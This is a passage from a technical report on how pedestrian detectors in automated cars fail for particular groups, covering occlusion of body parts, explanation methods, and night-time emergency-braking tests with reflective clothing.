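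Some methods need no labelled attributes. They group images by their representation inside a neural network and look for groups with many errors. These methods can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, but the groups are often hard to interpret. In Gannamaneni and colleagues' comparison on the celebrity portraits, the worst group found by one such method, DOMINO, contained 64% of all the missed people. So many errors are unlikely to have one cause, and the group gives engineers little idea of which images to collect.

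### Finding the cause of a weakness

A high miss rate in a group does not prove that the group's defining attribute causes the misses, because the people in it may also be farther away or more often hidden. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, developed a test for this using 24,424 simulated pedestrians from CARLA. The simulator's pedestrians come from a set of numbered 3D figures, and a network did clearly worse on figures 9 and 23 than on the others.

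To find out why, they compared similar cases. For each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups, the program searched the other group for the one most similar in distance, visibility, size and position in the image. It discarded pairs that were too different and averaged the difference in performance over the rest. Performance here was the IoU between the pixels that the network marked as a pedestrian and the correct ones. The table shows how far figures 9 and 23 fell behind the four best figures, before and after matching:

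| Compared with | Figure 9, all | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, all | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Figure 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Figure 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Figure 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Matching almost eliminated the gap for figure 9, so the gap probably arose because that figure had appeared in harder situations. More training images of it would probably have helped little. The gap for figure 23 grew slightly after matching, which suggests that the network had trouble with the figure itself. Figure 23 also had only half as many training examples as figure 26, which the network detected best.

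The experiment excluded pedestrians that the network missed completely, so it explains differences in how accurately the network outlined people, and only indirectly why it might miss them. Matching also controls only for recorded attributes. If figure 23 had mostly stood in front of dark walls, and nobody had recorded the background, the method would have attributed the effect of the walls to the figure.

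Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, dealt with overlapping causes in another way. They measured how strongly each of many factors was associated with missed pedestrians in nuScenes. They then trained a separate model to predict the misses from all the factors together and calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. For three camera-based detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion stood out in both analyses. The two analyses differed more for the three lidar-based detectors, but the pedestrian's speed and posture stood out in the single-factor results. Those detectors tended to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that the model trained to predict misses may not reflect the true causes.

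Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children are small, and show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. Brandão adds that children run, play and bend down more than adults, and are rare in training images. Matching each child with an adult of the same height in the image would show how much of the gap remains.

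Knowing why a detector misses children would help engineers repair it, but would not change the risk to a child. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. A 1.1 m child therefore appears as tall as a 1.75 m adult who is 1.6 times as far away. If only size matters, a detector that reliably finds adults from 40 m will reliably find this child from about 25 m, so the car has 15 m less to stop.

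### Small groups and missing labels

Even a serious weakness can be hard to measure in a small group. In a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, about 20 would use wheelchairs. If the detector missed ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 30% to 70%. If it missed none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, more than three times the rate for everyone else.

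Detecting smaller weaknesses requires many more people. To distinguish a miss rate of 8% among wheelchair users from 4% among other pedestrians, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, Wiesbrock's planning formula for a fair test requires about 370 wheelchair users. If they make up 2% of pedestrians, the test set would need about 18,500 pedestrians to include that many. A team could reach that number much faster by recording wheelchair users on purpose. A group's miss rate does not depend on its share of the test set, as long as the people recorded are otherwise typical of the group.

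With small groups, a gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. Li and colleagues report that three of the four specialised detectors no longer showed significant age bias in rain, and suggest that rain may reduce bias. But the average gap between children and adults was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it. Judging by the percentages, the rainy images contained only about 20 children, so the test had little chance of detecting even a large difference.

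Groups defined by several attributes are even smaller. If 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, 3% are children and a quarter of encounters happen at night, about 1 pedestrian in 6,700 is a child in a wheelchair at night, assuming the three are unrelated. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1% of these children takes 299 independent trials without a miss, and a random sample would need about two million pedestrians to include that many.

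Finally, an audit cannot test an attribute that nobody has labelled. Li and colleagues left out disability because they considered it too hard to identify consistently in images from a vehicle's camera, and the other audits described here did not label it either. So none of them can measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users, or people with other unlabelled attributes, such as walking frames or reflective clothing. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) includes disability by changing the written description of a pedestrian, which is easier than varying photographs. But it tests whether a language model decides to yield, which requires that the car has already detected the person.

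## Detectors that depend on particular body parts

Most driving datasets record, at best, roughly how much of a pedestrian is hidden. Few record which body parts are visible, and this matters if a detector finds people mainly by one part, such as the legs.

Ordinary training can produce such a dependence because it adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images, without specifying what a person is. If nearly every labelled pedestrian has two visible legs, and few other things in a street have that shape, a network can predict most labels from legs alone. The remaining error is then small, so further training does little to make the network recognise a head and shoulders on their own. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for rules like this, which work on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions.

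A detector may depend on a different body part from the one an engineer would choose. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) argues for using the head, which is near the top centre of a standing person and looks much the same from person to person, whereas legs and hands move and are often hidden by other people in a crowd. But a network can learn to rely on any cue that works in its training images, most of which show people in full. *PSC-Net* (2020) notes that detectors trained on full-body boxes typically assume that the whole pedestrian is visible.

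### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose detector A misses 5% of people with visible legs and 60% of people with hidden legs, while detector B misses 7.75% of both. In a test set where 5% of the pedestrians have hidden legs, A's miss rate is:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%

The two detectors tie. On a street where parked cars hide the legs of 40% of pedestrians, A's miss rate is:

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%

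Suppose detector A misses 5% of pedestrians whose legs are visible and 60% of those whose legs are hidden, while detector B misses 7.75% of both groups. If only 2% of the test pedestrians had hidden legs, A would miss 6.1% overall and look like the better detector. Testing on more images from the same streets would only make the developers more confident in the wrong choice. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons excludes people whom a car hides from the waist down, so A would miss 5% there and B 7.75%.

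Splitting the results by leg visibility shows the difference between A and B. Among 1,000 test pedestrians, about 50 have hidden legs, and A misses about 30 of these while B misses about four.

### Equal scores from the same training procedure

A and B could come from the same training procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those networks may still behave very differently on other data. To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same images 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary images and on altered copies:

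| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary images was also little help in predicting its score on altered ones, since the confidence intervals for all these correlations included zero. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, showed the same pattern. These networks were all classifiers, so scores may vary more or less between pedestrian detectors.

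Other shortcuts arise because they improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in those images, so the best-scoring network had to use them, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. A detector's dependence on legs can have either origin. When 5% of the test pedestrians have hidden legs, the score does not distinguish A from B, and engineers could train several versions and pick the one that does best on those pedestrians. When the share is 2% and the training images are similar, relying on legs improves the score, and the engineers need to change the training images or the training objective.

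D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can distinguish such networks. Engineers can split the results by an attribute, test on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, or alter one thing in an image and compare the outputs before and after the change.

### Misses by joint and posture

Khoshkdahan and colleagues split the results of eight detectors by joint and posture. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 34,720 EuroCity Persons images. An extended version of the dataset gives the direction of each pedestrian's body and the positions of 17 joints and facial points, each labelled as visible or hidden. A point counts as hidden if an object, another person or the pedestrian's own body covers it.

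A program derived the postures from the joint positions:

- The legs are "aligned" if both knees are nearly straight and the legs are close together. They are "non-aligned" if either knee bends by more than 12°, or if the lines from hip to ankle spread by more than 10° from a point above the ankles. Aligned legs usually mean that a person is standing, and non-aligned legs that the person is walking.
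- The elbows count as bent if at least one bends by 90° or more, as when someone holds a phone.
- A person within 60° of facing the camera is in front view, a person within 60° of facing directly away is in back view, and everyone else is in side view.

Five of the detectors specialise in pedestrians. Two more are general versions of YOLOv12, and the last is the smaller of these after extra training on CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a lower-body joint (hip, knee or ankle) went with a miss rate 21.1 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. It varied greatly between detectors. The last three columns show how many points higher the miss rate was when the camera could not see the named part:

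| Detector | Overall miss rate | Left ankle | Left shoulder | Left ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| YOLOv12-X, general | 18.9% | 32.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 |
| YOLOv12-S, general | 19.8% | 32.7 | 14.7 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv12-S, extra training | 22.9% | 20.9 | 12.7 | 6.0 |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 | 15.7 | 6.6 |
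| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 | 15.5 | 5.6 |

The general YOLOv12-S missed fewer people than CSP, but its ankle gap was almost twice as large. A developer comparing overall miss rates at this threshold would prefer YOLOv12-S, even though it could be the worse choice on a street where parked cars hide pedestrians' ankles.

The overall miss rate masked this weakness even though hidden joints were common, whereas a weakness in detecting wheelchair users can be masked because they are rare. On average, 39.3% of the joints were hidden. If that share also holds for the lower body, the eight detectors' average miss rate of 22.5% combines about 14% for people with the joint visible and 35% for people with it hidden.

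A gap can shrink partly because the detector misses more people in the group it detects better. Extra training reduced YOLOv12-S's ankle gap from 32.7 to 20.9 points. By the same rough calculation, its miss rate fell only from about 40% to 36% for people with a hidden ankle, and rose from about 7% to 15% for people with a visible one. Part of that rise may come from lower confidence scores, because the extra training reduced the overall miss rate from 5.9% to 3.4% when every box was counted, regardless of its score. Engineers need the miss rate of each group as well as the gap.

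Posture mattered less than hidden joints. At the same threshold, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with aligned legs than for people with their legs apart or bent. For the two general YOLOv12 detectors, the gap was more than 11 points. The miss rate for people in side view was 3.0 points higher than for people in front view and 6.3 points higher than for people in back view. Khoshkdahan and colleagues stress the side view because people crossing a car's path are usually side-on to it. The detectors with the largest gaps for leg position did not have the largest gaps for side views. The difference in miss rate between side and back views was 10.1 points for CSP but only 2.8 points for the larger general YOLOv12.

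The detectors also missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow, although three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. A bent arm may make a more distinctive outline.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels to check whether small, distant figures caused these differences. Every gap kept its direction, and the average posture gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the program may misjudge a joint that bends towards or away from the camera, because it works from flat images.

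### What hidden legs do and do not prove

These gaps are enough to warn a developer that detectors miss people with hidden legs more often. But they do not establish that the detectors depend on legs, because people with hidden legs differ from other people in several ways.

Hidden legs might hurt detection more than a hidden head because they leave less of the person visible. The legs make up 36% of the body's surface and the head 9%, according to the rule of nines, which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. If a detector used every patch of the body equally, hiding both legs would hurt detection about four times as much as hiding the head. The measured gap for lower-body joints is 4.5 times the gap for the head, so the amount of visible body might explain most of the difference. The comparison is rough, since a hidden lower-body joint may be only one ankle.

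The head figures are hard to interpret because about 30% of the pedestrians had their backs to the camera. Their eyes and noses counted as hidden while their heads were in full view, and the detectors found them more easily than people facing the camera. A small difference in detection when the eyes are hidden is therefore weak evidence of how the detectors perform when an umbrella covers the whole head.

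The scoring rule can also turn a detection into a miss. EuroCity Persons boxes cover the whole body, including an estimate of the hidden part. Suppose a car hides the lower 55 pixels of a person 100 pixels tall, and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible 45. The IoU is 0.45, below the required 0.5, so the person counts as missed. Hiding only the top 13 pixels, about the height of the head, would leave an IoU of 0.87. This may be one reason for the large gaps of the general YOLOv12 detectors, which were trained on COCO, a general image collection whose boxes enclose only the visible part of an object. Extra training on CityPersons, whose boxes cover the whole body, reduced the gap.

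People with hidden legs also differ from fully visible people in their surroundings and distance. They tend to stand behind cars, walls or other people, whose edges run close to their own outlines. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI and 3% of fully visible ones, but that the partly or largely hidden people were also farther away, at an average of 16.9 m compared with 13.2 m for the fully visible ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' check on taller figures reduces the concern about distance for their own data, but the other concerns remain.

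Comparing people with equal amounts of hidden body would deal with one of these differences. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues came close to doing this in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). They collected images of 820 pedestrians, some behind real obstacles and others behind objects pasted into the image, and estimated how much of each body was hidden, from 0 to 99%. All seven detectors they tested got worse as more of the body was hidden, and the number of people detected generally began to drop markedly once more than half the body was hidden.

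For three of the detectors, Gilroy and colleagues then separated the people with a visible head from the 252 with a hidden one. Performance declined in both groups as occlusion increased, so they concluded that the detectors had no bias towards visible heads. The similar declines show that detectors get worse at finding people as more of the body is hidden, even when the head is visible. They do not rule out a bias, because a detector could decline in both groups and still do better in one of them at every level of occlusion. The 252 people were also spread over ten levels, which leaves about 25 people with a hidden head for each comparison. The result does fit the small head gap in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data. Gilroy and colleagues made no corresponding comparison for legs.

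### Covering parts of the same person

A more direct test is to cover the legs of a pedestrian the detector has already found and run the detector again. The person, distance and lighting stay the same, so the covering must have caused any change in the output.

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, did this with KITTI images. They pasted a cardboard box over each pedestrian's upper body, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over everything below the waist. Besides an ordinary small YOLO detector, they trained one to find only the upper halves of people and another to find only the lower halves. The table gives average precision for pedestrians on a scale from 0 to 100:

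| Detector | No covering | Upper body covered | Lower body covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 87.4 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Upper half | 85.2 | 58.4 | 82.3 |
| Lower half | 84.5 | 78.7 | 63.8 |

Covering the upper body made the whole-body detector either miss the person or lose more than 50 points of confidence in 8.3% of the frames with pedestrians, while covering the lower body did so in only 1.0%. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body is considerably more important for detection, which is the opposite of what the gaps found by Khoshkdahan and colleagues suggest.

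Several things may explain the disagreement. Average precision differed by only 2.6 points between the two coverings, so the contrast is much weaker on that measure. The experiment used 314 images with pedestrians, so the lost frames number about 26 and 3, and neighbouring KITTI frames can show the same person. The two studies also tested different detectors, which may depend on different body parts because of underspecification.

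The pasted objects affected detection in ways other than hiding body parts. The lower-half detector lost 5.8 points when the box covered the upper body, even though the legs were still visible. The whole-body detector missed one pedestrian in the original image but detected them once the box was added. Turning the images grey made the whole-body detector lose 14.3% of its frames, more than covering the upper body did.

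Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain the underlying difficulty in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Removing pixels from an image means putting others in their place, and blacked-out pixels are themselves an unusual pattern. In one of their examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network classified an image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when random squares were missing. Jain and colleagues found that transformer networks avoid much of the problem because they process an image as separate patches, so engineers can leave some patches out altogether.

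For other networks, a control can separate dependence on legs from the other effects of covering them. Engineers can use the same object to cover the legs, an equal area of the torso, and an equal area of the background beside the person. Suppose a detector that finds 1,000 people loses 50 when the object covers the background, 120 when it covers part of the torso and 400 when it covers the legs. Of those 400 losses, the object alone accounts for about 50, and covering some part of the body accounts for about 70 more. The other 280 suggest that the detector depends on legs in particular.

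Detectors still need separate tests with real obstacles. *Robust Real-Time Monocular Human Pose Estimation with Insole-Based Sensor Fusion* (2026), which concerns the related task of locating a person's joints, used both artificial masks and a real obstacle. The masks covered the legs and allowed a comparison with the same movements unmasked. A real desk in front of the person did not allow that comparison, but it showed whether the system could handle an actual obstacle.

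### Maps of the pixels that matter

Covering one body part at a time tests only the parts an engineer thought of. An attribution map, or saliency map, instead shows how strongly each region of an image influenced the output. One way to make such a map is to cover many random regions and record how much the detection changes each time. The regions that change the detection most when covered appear brightest. D-RISE, a method of this kind for detectors, measures changes in both the position of the box and the type of object, as *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) explains. If the legs are bright in many maps, the engineer has reason to suspect that the detector depends on them.

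A map can look convincing and still be wrong. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* that people almost always judge maps for segmentation networks by how plausible they look, which does not guarantee that the bright pixels drive the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, some methods produced maps that hardly changed when the network's weights changed. Such a map can show a person's outline without revealing anything about how the network found them.

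Researchers therefore often check maps with a deletion test, which removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest on the map, and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. This again raises the problem of what to replace the pixels with, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the result also depends on the size of the deleted patches. Researchers have mostly validated such tests for detectors on a single dataset and outside driving. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* treats it as an open question whether a method that gives faithful maps on one driving dataset also does so on another.

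In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts. They added artificial signals to training images, so that they knew which networks relied on them, and examined attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in networks that had none. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, based on a comparison of explanations from networks with and without a planted one.

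Legs are an easier case for attribution maps because they are visible and an engineer can look for them specifically. The maps can still give false indications, though, and even an accurate map only shows what the detector used in one image. The same detector might use the torso when the legs are hidden. And when the detector misses a person, it produces no box for a map to explain. Attribution maps are therefore more useful for choosing which body parts to cover in a test than for replacing that test.

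### Body parts inside the network

Concept analysis looks for representations of body parts in a detector's intermediate layers, so it can also be used to study people the detector missed. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) applied it to two general detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They left both networks unchanged and trained small additional models that use a layer's output to predict where the image shows an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle.

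They then checked the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Let a be the score for a body part at some pixel, and b the score of a detected person there. In one version of the method, the strength of the alarm is:

alarm = a × (1 − b)

If a layer indicates a leg with a score of 0.9 and the detector reports a person with a score of 0.1, the alarm is 0.81. If the person's score is 0.95, the alarm drops to 0.045. A strong alarm means the network detected a body part but did not report the person it belongs to.

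The alarms revealed missed people, but not reliably. When one image in which the detector missed a large area of a person was compared with one in which it did not, the method gave the faulty image the stronger alarm about 70% of the time for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would achieve 50%. With a strict alarm threshold for EfficientDet, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but they found only about a tenth of the faulty images.

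Schwalbe and colleagues also inspected the images that broke the rule most clearly. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden by an object, the angle of view or the edge of the image. A test that covered only legs would not have found this weakness. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an obstacle divided a person into separate visible pieces. They did not estimate how often each problem occurs.

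The additional models were inaccurate. Their leg masks had an IoU of about 0.3 with the correct masks, and their ankle masks 0.2 or less. A bad mask can raise a false alarm or hide a real fault. If no layer detects any part of a person, the rule raises no alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues add that rules about anatomy can carry human bias and lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, a rule that expects two legs would work poorly for some wheelchair users.

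Finding a concept in a layer does not prove that the detector uses it. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) found that the internal representation of body parts was mostly the same whether people appeared large or small in the image. That is useful, but later layers could still ignore the arms and base the detection on the legs.

### A detector structured by body parts

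In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation defended in December 2025, Feifel builds body parts into the detector from the start. An earlier design in the dissertation let the network choose its own prototypes, or typical examples of pedestrians. That design detected people well, but when Feifel looked at the pedestrians closest to each prototype, it was hard to tell what distinguished one prototype from another. The later design therefore fixes four concepts in advance: head, torso, arm and leg.

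For each small region of the image, the network computes a list of numbers z that describes it. Each body part has a reference list x of the same length, and the network compares the two by their squared distance:

distance = Σ (zₖ − xₖ)²

The network labels a region as a leg if z, its representation of the region, is close enough to the reference for legs. Training pulls the representations of regions that show the same body part towards the reference for that part and pushes those of the background away. The network also predicts ordinary bounding boxes, and a simple rule can check that each box contains at least one recognised body part.

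Feifel compared this detector with one that also labels body parts but has no such structure. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent for clearly visible people in the foreground, counting only ghost detections as false positives. SynPeDS is a dataset of computer-generated street scenes, and MDLA and HRNet are backbones:

| Training and test images | Ordinary detector | Structured detector |
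|---|---|---|
| SynPeDS, with MDLA | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| SynPeDS, with HRNet | 3.24 | 3.38 |
| Trained on SynPeDS, tested on real Cityscapes images, with MDLA | 11.74 | 9.98 |

On synthetic images the structure made little difference to detection, which is a good result because engineers might expect a more transparent network to have a higher miss rate. The benefit was clearer on real images, where the overlap between predicted and correct body parts rose from 48% to 60%. Additional training on unlabelled real images reduced the structured detector's miss rate to 3.09%. An ordinary detector trained on labelled real images had a miss rate of 0.24%, so synthetic images did not replace real labels.

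Feifel also measured how well the network separated the body parts from each other and from the background, on a scale from −1 to 1. The structured detector scored 0.85 and the ordinary one 0.52. Changing the colours of the images lowered the structured detector's score by 0.04, and changing the brightness had no measurable effect. An engineer can use these scores to check the network's internal structure directly, which is difficult in a detector trained only to produce boxes.

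Neither these results nor the miss rates above show that the detector finds people without visible legs, because the miss rates cover only clearly visible pedestrians. A covering test on both detectors would show whether the structure reduces the dependence on any one body part. The method also needs body-part labels, which are easy to produce in a simulator but laborious to add to photographs, and it processes each image separately.

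The network is also limited because it recognises parts region by region and has no step that assembles them into a person. *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) points out that in crowds, the detected parts of the person in front tend to get mixed up with those of the person behind. A badly placed box could therefore pass Feifel's check because it contains another person's leg.

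## Common conditions that test protocols omit

Clothing can affect detection even when the whole body is in view. Road workers, police officers and rescue crews wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them in the dark, as do many other people in winter. In recent track tests, some production cars braked for a pedestrian in dark clothes but not for one in reflective clothes. Standard tests had missed this weakness because nobody had listed clothing as a condition to vary.

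In a track test, a car drives towards a dummy that crosses the road, and instruments record whether and when the car brakes. The test protocol fixes the speed, the dummy's path and its appearance so that results from different cars are comparable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, dresses both the adult and child dummies in its standard test in black shirts and blue trousers (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Every other outfit therefore has a share q(x) of zero in the risk formula.

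IIHS runs such tests on a large scale. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 trials with 212 vehicles. But more trials with the mannequin in the same outfit only reduce uncertainty about how vehicles respond to that outfit.

### Four outfits and three lighting levels

Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied a pedestrian dummy's clothing in an IIHS study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 SUVs, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a retroreflective jacket over black, or black with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, such as a car's headlights.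 Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing, and the US highway authority recommends 20 lux.

The table shows the average percentage by which the Honda and the Mazda slowed down with low beams. A car that avoids the dummy scores 100.

| Car | Added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
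| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 33 | 58 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 |

The Forester hit the dummy in one of its 53 trials, when the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux. The CR-V hit it in 84% of trials and the CX-5 in 88%. These percentages do not estimate how often the cars would hit people on the road, because Kidd and Spivey tested every combination of clothing and lighting about equally often.

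The evidence that clothing matters is clearest for the CX-5, which slowed for black clothes at every lighting level but never when the same clothes had reflective strips. The CR-V did not slow for any outfit on the unlit road with low beams, so only its trials with added light can show an effect of clothing. With 20 lux, it slowed by 39% for black clothes and not at all for the jacket or the strips. It did best with the dummy in white, so light-coloured clothing was not the problem.

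IIHS had already rated two of these cars at night with its standard dummies. The Forester received the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V the second-highest, "advanced". The standard test ranked the two cars in the right order but did not show that the CR-V might fail to respond to a reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey note that test organisations design their dummies to look like a person to various sensors, and warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly around the dummies.

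### Darkness combined with high-visibility clothing

Test protocols once omitted darkness too. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes tests in full darkness of eight small SUVs that already had ratings from a daylight evaluation. IIHS reports that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes in real traffic by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. IIHS now emphasises night-time performance in its ratings.

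Some cars have since improved at night. The American Automobile Association repeated its 2019 night test with newer versions of the same four models for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The cars drove at 25 mph with low beams and no street lighting, and an adult dummy in ordinary clothes crossed at walking pace. In 2019, the cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs without warning or braking. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

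AAA then dressed the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the kind that road workers wear. The table shows in how many of five runs each car avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
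| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. It stopped for the same clothes every time by day, and it reacted to ordinary clothes in three of five runs at night, so only a test that combines darkness with reflective clothing reveals the complete failure. The combined night results obscure it, because the share of avoided collisions rises from 60% to 65% with high-visibility clothing, which suggests that the clothing helps slightly.

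Five runs is a small sample. If the clothing made no difference, all three of the Accord's reactions would fall among the runs with ordinary clothes by chance about one time in 12. The CR-V's similar results make chance a less likely explanation, although the two Hondas may not use the same software.

In Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, says that manufacturers are getting better at passing the standard tests, but their systems do worse outside them. According to the same article, AAA and IIHS ran these tests at 25 mph, but more than 80% of US pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 happened on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph.

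### Six cars at their own reference speeds

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published night tests of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The testers drove each car at several speeds towards dummies without reflective clothing. In each scenario, they set the car's reference speed to the highest speed at which it avoided a collision, and then changed the dummies' clothing.

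All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest. When the dummy wore standard reflective workwear, nearly all the cars either failed to recognise it or recognised it far too late to brake. Every car recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it had reflective clothing and a school bag.

The exception was the Mercedes, which recognised a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. But Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that it also had trouble with the workwear, warning too late or braking without fully preventing the collision.

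The reference speed makes each car its own control. If a car avoids a dummy in dark clothes and then hits one in workwear at the same speed, the clothing is the likely reason. The method is also very sensitive, because a car at its limit has no margin. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² and can only just stop in time from 50 km/h will hit the pedestrian at about 31 km/h if it starts braking 0.3 seconds later. A collision in this test could therefore result from a short delay, although ADAC's description of the failures suggests that most were worse than that.

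A car at the limit of its performance might also avoid the dummy in one run and hit it in the next, even if the dummy wears the same clothes. For the adult dummy, the runs with the vest are evidence against this explanation, because all six cars avoided a collision.

ADAC says the results cannot be used to compare the cars, because each had its own reference speed. Suppose one car has a reference speed of 60 km/h and hits the dummy in workwear, while another has a reference speed of 30 km/h and stops. The first car might also have stopped from 30 km/h, so the test does not show which car is better at avoiding a dummy in workwear.

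ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing. Drivers see it much better in the dark, and ADAC considers this benefit far greater than the risk that an emergency braking system will fail to react.

### Low reflectors as a possible cause

ADAC suspects that the fault lies more in the software that classifies road users than in the cameras and other sensors. The car would then register an object ahead but not classify it as a pedestrian. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, an ADAC spokesman says the club's experts think reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. This would explain why the cars stopped for a vest, which has no reflectors below the waist, but not for workwear with reflective trousers.

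Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that ADAC did not determine why any particular car failed. Some of the six cars had only cameras and others had cameras and radar, so the results do not show that one type of sensor is at fault.

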